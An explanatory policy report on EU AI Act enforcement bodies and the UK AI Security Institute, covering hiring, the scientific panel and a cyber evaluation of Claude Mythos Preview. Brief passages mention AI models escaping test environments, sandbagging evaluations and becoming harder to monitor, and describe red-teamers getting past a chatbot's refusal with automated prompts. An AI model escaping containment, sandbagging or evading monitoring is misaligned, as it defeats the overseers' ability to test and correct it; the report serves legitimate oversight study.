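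The lead scientific adviser is now Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, such as autonomous vehicles. His job covers the assessment, testing and evaluation of general-purpose models. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment to the start of enforcement in summer 2026. The office therefore helped to write its guidelines, saw the code of practice for model developers through to completion and built up its testing capacity without a lead scientific adviser.

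### Pay, speed and nationality

Recent AI Office job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Since no public body will match that, the Commission's more relevant competitors are probably universities, think tanks and other governments' institutes. It loses some people to them whom it might have kept, including at least two who moved in 2025 to the UK AI Security Institute, which can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality.

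Selection takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, said some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Employees must also be EU citizens, which rules out many AI workers in London or Zurich. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that very few Europeans have the right expertise and that many of them have moved to the United States or to European cities with more AI work than Brussels.

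The balance between the 27 member states can also affect selection. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, doubts that any fixed quota exists for employees and thinks the pressure for national balance comes from an unstated political wish for a range of perspectives. For secondees, written rules require the Commission to ensure a geographical and gender balance when it plans secondments, and to correct a serious imbalance across the Commission or within a department. If the three best candidates for a post in adversarial testing were all Dutch, and the department already had many Dutch secondees, a head of unit might have to look for a candidate from another country.

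Most of these rules solve a real problem. A fixed pay scale prevents managers from rewarding friends and spares the Commission from having to justify paying a young engineer more than the director. A standard test gives candidates without contacts in Brussels the same chance as those who have them. There is a security argument for the citizenship requirement, since staff will read confidential documents about some of the most valuable software in the world. A mix of nationalities helps because governments are more likely to accept a decision against a popular AI product if the office that made it doesn't seem to be dominated by France or Germany.

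These arguments are weakest for one-year contracts and slow selection. A short first contract gives the Commission flexibility, but it means a specialist must move to Brussels for a job that may end after 12 months, and the people with the best alternatives are the most likely to decline. Faster selection would do little to reduce fairness, since a multiple-choice test is just as impartial in the second week as in the fifth month. The Commission could fix both problems without changing its pay scale, and trying this would be cheaper than creating a special salary grade for AI researchers.

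Money is only part of the explanation. Jan Brauner, who had worked at Oxford and the research organisation RAND, became the safety unit's first member, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute, although people usually move the other way. The AI Office has legal powers over frontier AI developers, which a university can't offer a researcher who cares about how governments handle the technology.

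### What the staff can do to a company

Until August 2026 the office depended largely on companies' goodwill for information and access to models. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed European politicians that spring, one of them asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Virkkunen replied in part that companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models from August. In the meantime Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, but it could withdraw that offer.

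The powers that began on 2 August formally belong to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, require the company to fix a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines. McNeil adds that it may interview company employees during investigations and has set up a confidential channel for them to report illegal conduct. The channel may help the Commission learn of documents it would not otherwise know to request.

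A case would probably begin with questions to the company. Under Article 91 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting information. It can then request the documentation the Act requires the company to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request. If documents are not enough, the office can test the model. The Commission can then order the company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

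The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

The office first used the powers on 24 August, when it sent out formal requests for information, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to over 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know about cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The safety unit has little more than one staff member for each company that received a request.

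The quality of those readers matters more than usual here, because a company can give a truthful and reassuring answer to a question that was slightly too narrow. Suppose a company replies that it encrypts its model weights and limits access to 50 employees. A lawyer can check that the answer is complete, but someone who has worked on a large training run would also ask about the copies that the system saves automatically every few hours during training, and who can access them.

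On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents broke out of test environments, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that recall is the strongest measure in the Act and that the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before. To carry out that threat, the Commission would need evidence that could withstand a challenge from a very well-funded legal team. The Act gives companies procedural rights, and evaluation results that researchers would post online as a first draft may not be good enough. The test has to be repeatable, and someone has to be able to explain why a high score means danger in the real world.

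### Outside evaluators

The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides for independent experts to carry out evaluations on the office's behalf. This is a way around the hiring problem, because the Commission's salary grades don't apply to a contractor's employees. A team that already has a laboratory for testing whether models help with biological weapons can also start much sooner than one whose members still have to pass the multiple-choice test.

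Using contractors can create conflicts of interest, because few organisations can run such tests and the same ones may also work for AI companies. A firm that tested a model for its developer before release and declared it safe should not test it again for the regulator. Contractors can help a small technical staff do more, but the office still needs its own experts to judge the results, because a model may have appeared safe only by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on the tests).

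### Can a secondee serve two governments?

The European Commission's rules require seconded national experts to act solely in the interests of the EU and not to seek or take instructions from any government. Secondees need permission for outside work and must tell their head of unit about any personal interest in a case. They may not hold a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if the stake could impair their independence. Their duty of loyalty and discretion continues after they leave. If a secondee breaks these rules, the Commission can end the secondment without notice.

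In practice, a secondee's independence is less clear-cut. The home employer pays the salary, will decide on the next promotion and can end the secondment at three months' notice, or immediately if its "essential interests" require it. Secondees can also get up to two days of special leave a year to visit that employer. Knowing this, they may feel pressure to protect its interests even if nobody instructs them to. For example, the AI Office might assign an official from the French economy ministry to examine a model from Mistral, France's leading developer. The official may be scrupulously fair and still find it hard to write a finding that would force Mistral to withdraw its flagship product.

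The conflict-of-interest rules don't fit this case very well. The rules on personal interests deal mainly with family and money, not with a government's wish to protect a company. The employer's written confirmation doesn't help much either, because it leaves the ministry to judge whether its own interests create a conflict.

Some posts are also designed to place the secondee between the Commission and the member states. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) describes a job in the AI Office's innovation unit that involves acting as a contact point for member states and preparing meetings of the AI Board, where those states are represented. Knowing how officials in a national ministry think is a qualification for such a post. The Commission says it wants secondments to spread experience of EU policy among national administrations. Member states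 enforce parts of the AI Act themselves, so a ministry benefits when its researcher returns after two years knowing how to evaluate a model. It could hardly have bought that expertise, and the researcher can pass it on without revealing any company's secrets.

A secondee can serve both governments when developing test methods, drafting guidance or coordinating with national authorities, because the two mostly want the same thing from that work. That may not hold when the office investigates a particular company. The simplest safeguard would be to keep secondees away from cases about developers from their own country, which would restrict the office little, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. But a government trying to attract an American company's new data centre may care just as much about the outcome of a case as one with a company of its own. For those cases,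 the office would do better to use contract agents, who don't have a ministry to go back to.

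## Independent experts under the EU AI Act: the code of practice and the scientific panel

The EU also uses outside researchers who keep their jobs at universities, think tanks and non-profits. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice in 2024 and 2025, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. Since June 2026, a scientific panel of 60 experts has advised the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the Act.

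### Thirteen volunteers write the code

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify what a good assessment looks like. The code of practice fills in such details. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while other developers have to convince the AI Office in some other way.

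The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs or vice-chairs of four working groups. Candidates needed expertise in at least one group's subject and experience of similar work, such as turning many people's comments into a single text. They had to declare their interests and have none, financial or otherwise, that might affect their impartiality. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs itself and did not pay them. It warned candidates to expect weekly work and "intensive working periods" between September 2024 and April 2025. OECD experts are also unpaid, but they give far less time.

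IEU Monitoring (2024), a site that republishes EU announcements, reproduced the list of chairs and vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Several vice-chairs were much earlier in their careers. Anka Reuel and Nitarshan Rajkumar were doctoral candidates, although Rajkumar had already co-founded the British AI Safety Institute while advising a minister. Alexander Zacherl had helped build that institute's technical team and had previously worked at DeepMind, so a past job in the industry did not rule a candidate out. The AI Office could also choose people from outside the EU, which it can't do when it hires staff. Bengio and Rajkumar are Canadian, and Rishi Bommasani is American.

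In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) attributes much of the code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who had practical experience and "put in countless hours". Zenner worked on the AI Act as an adviser to the member of parliament Axel Voss.

### From consultation to final text

Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, including AI developers, companies that build on their models, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups. They could comment on each draft in online meetings or in writing. The chairs and vice-chairs then decided what to change.

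The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, or 1,117 altogether. The Commission later put the total at over 1,600, which leaves roughly 500 for the third draft and other occasions. The larger total averages more than 120 submissions for each of the 13 drafters, and there were also 40 workshops.

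The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) explains that the drafters had little time after receiving comments on the first draft, so they concentrated on clarifying the text, adding detail and making the measures more proportionate to the risks.

The third draft, in March 2025, changed more. It had two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models, on documentation and copyright, and 16 for developers of models with systemic risk. It added a standard form for documenting a model and simplified the section on copyright. It also dropped key performance indicators, measurable targets for checking whether a company has kept its promises. The AI Office's original call had allowed for them, but the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version and tightened the reporting commitments instead.

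This made the code more flexible. The drafters had a reasonable argument for that, since methods for testing models change quickly and a target set in 2025 might measure the wrong thing by 2027. But it also made the code harder to check and shifted work to the AI Office's small safety unit. Anyone with the figures can see whether a company kept a promise to fix a certain share of serious flaws within 30 days, but if the company promises to report on how it handles serious flaws, someone at the AI Office has to read the report and judge whether the handling was good enough.

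The same draft committed signatories to start assessing and reducing systemic risks while a model was still in development. The Act itself generally exempts testing before release, a gap that OpenAI's escaped models exposed in July 2026. A company can use a voluntary code to promise to look for dangers earlier than the law clearly requires, though the code can't extend the law.

The drafters delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission and the AI Board then judged it adequate.

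### What companies and campaigners disliked

Companies complained that EU digital rules were too burdensome and pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a report by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Commission refused. Meta declined to sign the code, arguing that it went further than the Act. The Commission answers that the code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones. Both positions have some merit. Signing is voluntary, but a regulator that has approved one detailed way of complying may well judge companies that chose another way against it.

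The Commission promised that until August 2026 the AI Office would treat signatories of the code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

Because the code was written for developers, they had separate workshops with the chairs, starting in October 2024 (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). The AI Office promised to share the minutes with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, still complained that the developers had privileged access. It is hard to write workable rules for a training run without talking to people who have managed one. But the chairs announced extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the developers' models only with the third draft (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice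 published*, 2025), after they had settled most of the code's structure.

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, later raised an objection about enforcement in an open letter (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argue that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

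The code gave its drafters more influence than most unpaid advisers have, because the AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow it. But their control ended when the code was published. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently, so the companies still regularly discuss what the code means in practice. Four of the drafters, Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard, have a role again as members of the scientific panel.

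### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel can have at most 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms that the Commission can renew. The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. These 30 countries together must supply at least four-fifths of the members, so a full panel can have at most 12 members from other countries.

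Zenner reports that member states pushed for the quotas and could insist on them because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. He also wanted more specialists who had tested advanced models themselves, including people in their 20s and 30s, because earlier EU groups had relied too heavily on generalists.

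The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models, measuring training compute or protecting model weights from theft. Hundreds applied by the deadline of 14 September 2025. The Commission announced the experts it had chosen on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began.

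The European Commission's list has 49 members from the 30 countries and 11 from elsewhere, including two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Of the 30 countries, only Liechtenstein has no member, while Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three.

The quotas probably did less harm than Zenner feared, because they are based on nationality, so a small country can be represented by a researcher who has moved abroad. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, fills an Irish seat but works at the University of Cambridge, as do an Italian and a Spanish member. Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanians, works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The cap on outsiders may have mattered more, since the Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats available to them.

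### How the panel obtains information

Suppose the AI Office asks the panel whether a company has adequately tested a model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. After consulting the chair, the Commission can appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the task. It pays those three for the work but not the other 57 members, although it reimburses travel to the panel's activities.

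If the company has published only a summary of its tests, the rapporteur can ask for the full results with the agreement of at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the results and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office weighs the request against the need to protect the company's trade secrets. It must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request and give reasons if it refuses.

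If the AI Office agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the reply, for a limited time and after explaining how they will keep it safe. At least 17 of the 20 members who supported the request will therefore never see the reply and will have to trust three colleagues' account of it. This is a sensible way to protect information that could help a competitor or a terrorist, but it makes the choice of the three very important.

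National authorities that enforce other parts of the AI Act can ask for the panel's help too. The AI Office decides whether each request is justified and tries to share the experts' time fairly among countries.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert, a warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request.

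Issuing an alert requires a simple majority of all members, so at least 31 of the 60. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If 40 members voted and 28 supported an alert, it would fail despite having 70% of the votes. The panel's rules of procedure can make the majority easier to reach by allowing a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

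The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, for instance by demanding documents or testing the model. It can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the AI Office asks a question on 12 March and the panel answers on 2 April, the deadline moves from 15 March to 16 April. The regulation sets no limit on how often the AI Office may ask for more information.

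If the AI Office decides to act on an alert, it first informs the AI Board, and the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. If the Office decides against acting, it closes the alert. The panel can force the Office to make a decision but cannot make it explain that decision publicly. The Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for company information, but the rules on closing an alert include no such duty. The rules also do not expressly require anyone to publish the alert.

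Pay is another weakness. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid, and most of them have full-time jobs. The panel was designed to notice dangers that the AI Office has missed, so it would make sense to pay two or three people for the weeks it takes to document one properly. The expense would be tiny compared with the harm that a missed danger could do.

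A member preparing an alert may also struggle to get evidence, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can request company information. Members who suspect a problem would probably have to rely on public evidence or first ask the Commission to appoint one of them as rapporteur.

### The first six months

On 9 October 2026 the scientific panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI, and whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing.

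Virkkunen said the same day that the EU's rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still called it an open question whether the Act covered models that escaped from a test environment.

After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed since. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject of the October meeting. This is quite good evidence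 that the AI Office was listening to the panel, though it doesn't prove that the panel suggested the question.

The episode also shows that informal suggestions can be quicker than formal requests. The AI Office was already preparing to write to the companies, so experts could suggest questions without first collecting the 20 signatures needed for a formal request. Informal suggestions work only while the AI Office wants to know the same things as the panel.

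On 23 November the members met in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Almost a quarter of their two-year term had passed, and they were still deciding the scope of much of their work. This is understandable because the first months included an emergency, but the members will have to move faster to finish substantial studies before the term ends.

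There was no public record of a qualified alert by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no alert. The panel may have issued one confidentially, though it would have had little reason to do so over the escaped models, because the incidents were already in the news and the AI Office was investigating them. An alert would be more useful if a panel member found a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, or if the AI Office knew about a problem and hesitated to act.

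### Who counts as independent

The regulation bars panel members from being employees of an AI provider, or having a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The 2025 call for candidates was stricter because it left out that qualification. Read literally, it would have excluded anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, which is a contract with an AI provider. The regulation's wording is more workable, but somebody has to decide which contracts could affect a member's independence. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission significantly changed the conflict-of-interest rules between the draft and the final regulation.

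Independence is harder to judge for experts from organisations that test AI models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked for METR. Both organisations evaluate advanced models in cooperation with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside evaluator normally needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, and a developer that dislikes the findings can refuse access next time. The evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

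However, the ban on contracts applies to the expert. If a developer's agreement is with the expert's employer, the expert is not a party to it and can probably sit on the panel. The regulation deals with such ties mainly through disclosure. Members must declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations of interest with the members' biographies.

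The declaration form covers the past five years, including jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on advisory bodies and investments. A researcher who left an AI company in 2024 can therefore join the panel but has to list the job. The form also covers support that the expert's research institution has received from any organisation with an interest in the panel's work. Free access to an unreleased model could count as non-monetary support. It is less clear whether a fee for testing one would count as support, because it is payment for a service. A declaration might therefore show where a member works but not which AI companies are that employer's customers.

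In a 2024 letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued before the panel was selected that disclosing conflicts of interest would not be enough. It pointed to the money AI companies have spent on think tanks and universities, and quoted a former American safety official's view that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because no one can manage them. It also argued that an AI company could challenge a decision that relied on the panel, since a drug company had won a similar case over the impartiality of experts at the EU's top court in March 2024.

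Zenner takes nearly the opposite view. Many of the best researchers have had grants, testing contracts or policy work from the industry, and he thinks this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. The disagreement depends partly on whether Europe could find 60 capable people without ties to the industry. The ICCL thought this would not be difficult, since governments already fund the best academics. It may be right about many subjects, but few academics have tested an unreleased model from a leading developer, and they needed the developer's permission to do so.

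Zenner's argument works better for votes than for investigations. When 60 people vote on an alert, a few with ties to the company can't decide the result unless the vote is close. But only three people handle a task and read the confidential documents, so if one of them works for an organisation that depends on the company, the impartiality of the other 57 doesn't help much. The Commission can already take conflicts into account when it appoints the three. It should never appoint someone whose employer has an agreement with the company under examination.

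A similar rule for votes would make it harder to issue alerts about companies that work with many evaluators. If eight members abstained from a vote on an alert about OpenAI, the panel would still need 31 votes, now from 52 people, so the required share would rise from just over half to about 60%. The regulation leaves voting details to the panel's rules of procedure, and it would be better for members with a tie to declare it before voting than for all of them to abstain.

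The independence rule also covers only ties to AI providers. When the Center for AI Safety announced Mazeika's appointment, it said that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" its own objective of turning safety research into governance (CAIS, 2026). An employee of an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules may also be biased, but the drafters of the regulation were evidently less worried about that. Alessandro Abate, whom the AI Office made its lead scientific adviser in summer 2026, was still on the published list of panel members in November. If he remains a member, he could vote on an alert and then advise the office that has to decide how to respond.

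### The Advisory Forum

The ICCL suggested that experts with conflicts of interest could join the Advisory Forum instead. The Commission appointed this larger body on the same day as the panel, and some of its members openly represent companies.

| | Scientific panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 174 |
| Who sits on it | Individual experts | People from industry, civil society and academia, plus EU agencies and standards bodies |
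| Ties to AI companies | Restricted | Part of the purpose |
| Main subjects | General-purpose models and systemic risk | The whole AI Act, including technical standards |
| Leadership | A chair and a vice-chair | Two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests |
| Qualified alerts | Yes | No |

The membership figures come from Global Relay's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups*. At the Advisory Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata as co-chairs. They also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

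Moving evaluators from the panel to the Forum would remove the appearance of a conflict of interest, but they would lose the panel's means of obtaining confidential test results, which are the evidence they are best at interpreting.

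## The UK AI Security Institute: a research laboratory inside a ministry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs researchers to test advanced AI models, often before release, and to work out how to make them safer. It was testing unreleased models by February 2024, two and a half years before the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers. AISI has no such powers, so it can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

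### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak at 10 Downing Street and told him how fast their models were improving. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The government's small Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, tasked the institute with collecting evidence and building technical tools, because governments could not regulate AI well without understanding it better. The institute's name changed to AI Security Institute in February 2025.

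The technical team grew quickly, reaching over 30 researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director and previously at the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the team had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of that year. The researchers study whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they can manipulate people, and whether they behave as their developers intend.

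Some of this work is red-teaming. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

### Hiring and pay

AISI calls itself a start-up in government, for instance in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Unlike a start-up, it can't go bankrupt, but it does hire more like one than the European Commission does. Candidates for technical posts send a CV and a short statement. They then take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

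AISI has loosened the usual civil service rules but still follows some of them. The institute says interviews for its non-technical posts follow civil service requirements, although candidates don't have to answer in a rigid format such as STAR (situation, task, action, result). The larger exceptions, on nationality and pay, apply to technical staff.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status in the UK. Not every post requires security clearance, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires at least ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco could therefore start in a post without vetting but have to wait years before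 doing work that needs a clearance.

Staff below senior level can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The AI Office's recent job postings offered up to $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax. Part of a technical salary at AISI is a "technical talent allowance". Staff receive it as cash with the rest of their pay, but it doesn't count towards their pension, because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary only. On a £145,000 package made up of £65,000 in base salary and £80,000 in allowance, AISI would contribute £18,831 a year. If the whole package were base salary, it would contribute £42,007. A candidate comparing AISI with a university therefore needs to know how the salary is divided.

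Even so, many of the researchers gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. In return they get work that few universities could offer, with early access to unreleased models and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

### How many people and how much money

AISI had about 250 people in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical staff, and it is probably still at least that large. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but it probably counted only the technical staff. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so it almost certainly had not lost more than half its staff in nine months.

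Researchers are thus a minority of the laboratory's staff. Somebody has to negotiate access with companies, guard the models and brief ministers, and researchers who did all that would have little time left for testing.

The New York Times reported a budget of £360 million but did not say which years it covers. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, so the larger figure must be a total for several years. At that rate, £360 million would last almost five and a half years, or until about 2028 if counted from the taskforce's start in 2023. That assumes equal spending every year, and a new body rarely spends as much in its first year as in its third. The annual figure is safer to quote, and it is many times the roughly $10 million that the American equivalent was due to receive in 2026.

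The latest Budget added £500 million for purposes that include frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is unclear how much of this money will go to AISI.

### One evaluation from start to finish

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable frontier model so far (Anthropic, 2026). The company did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. Governments had reason to ask whether the model was really that dangerous or whether the warning was advertising.

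AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily. The two already worked together, and Anthropic had committed to doing so in an agreement with the British government. Six days is a short time to run, check and write up a set of tests, so AISI may well have started before the announcement.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. Capture-the-flag challenges each test a particular skill by having a model find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Researchers grade the challenges by difficulty and measure how often the model succeeds. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, and researchers count how many steps it completes.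 The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

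Most of the new model's lead came from the three attempts in which it got past the difficult middle of the attack and finished. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Because the sample is so small, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% by the standard exact method.

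AISI tested a newer version of the model in May, and Shah (2026) reported the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Range | April version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" (company network) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower" (industrial control systems) | Did not finish | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

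The model failed "Cooling Tower" in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly reached the rest, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI's researchers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The ranges had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had let it in, and said the tests did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The scores may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit.

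AISI published the findings on 13 April, with graphs of each model's progress and advice to organisations on basic security, such as installing updates and restricting access. It referred readers to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, after the two had just published joint guidance. AISI also shares findings privately with companies and security agencies, but it did not say in the post which officials it briefed on Mythos Preview.

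Some people still thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, notes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This was consistent with what AISI had written, that more models with such abilities were likely, and by early May AISI had seen GPT-5.5 finish one of the ranges too. AISI's evaluation gave governments a measurement from a body with no commercial interest in the model, less than a week after Anthropic's own claims.

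It also changed AISI's view of the trend. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The two new models were well ahead of even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

### Access that others can withdraw

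Five months later AISI had trouble getting Anthropic's models at all. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico this was "because they're American companies" and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

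The White House then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the first press report of the request, on 24 September, and the first report of its reversal, on 11 October. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before 24 September, so the interruption was probably longer.

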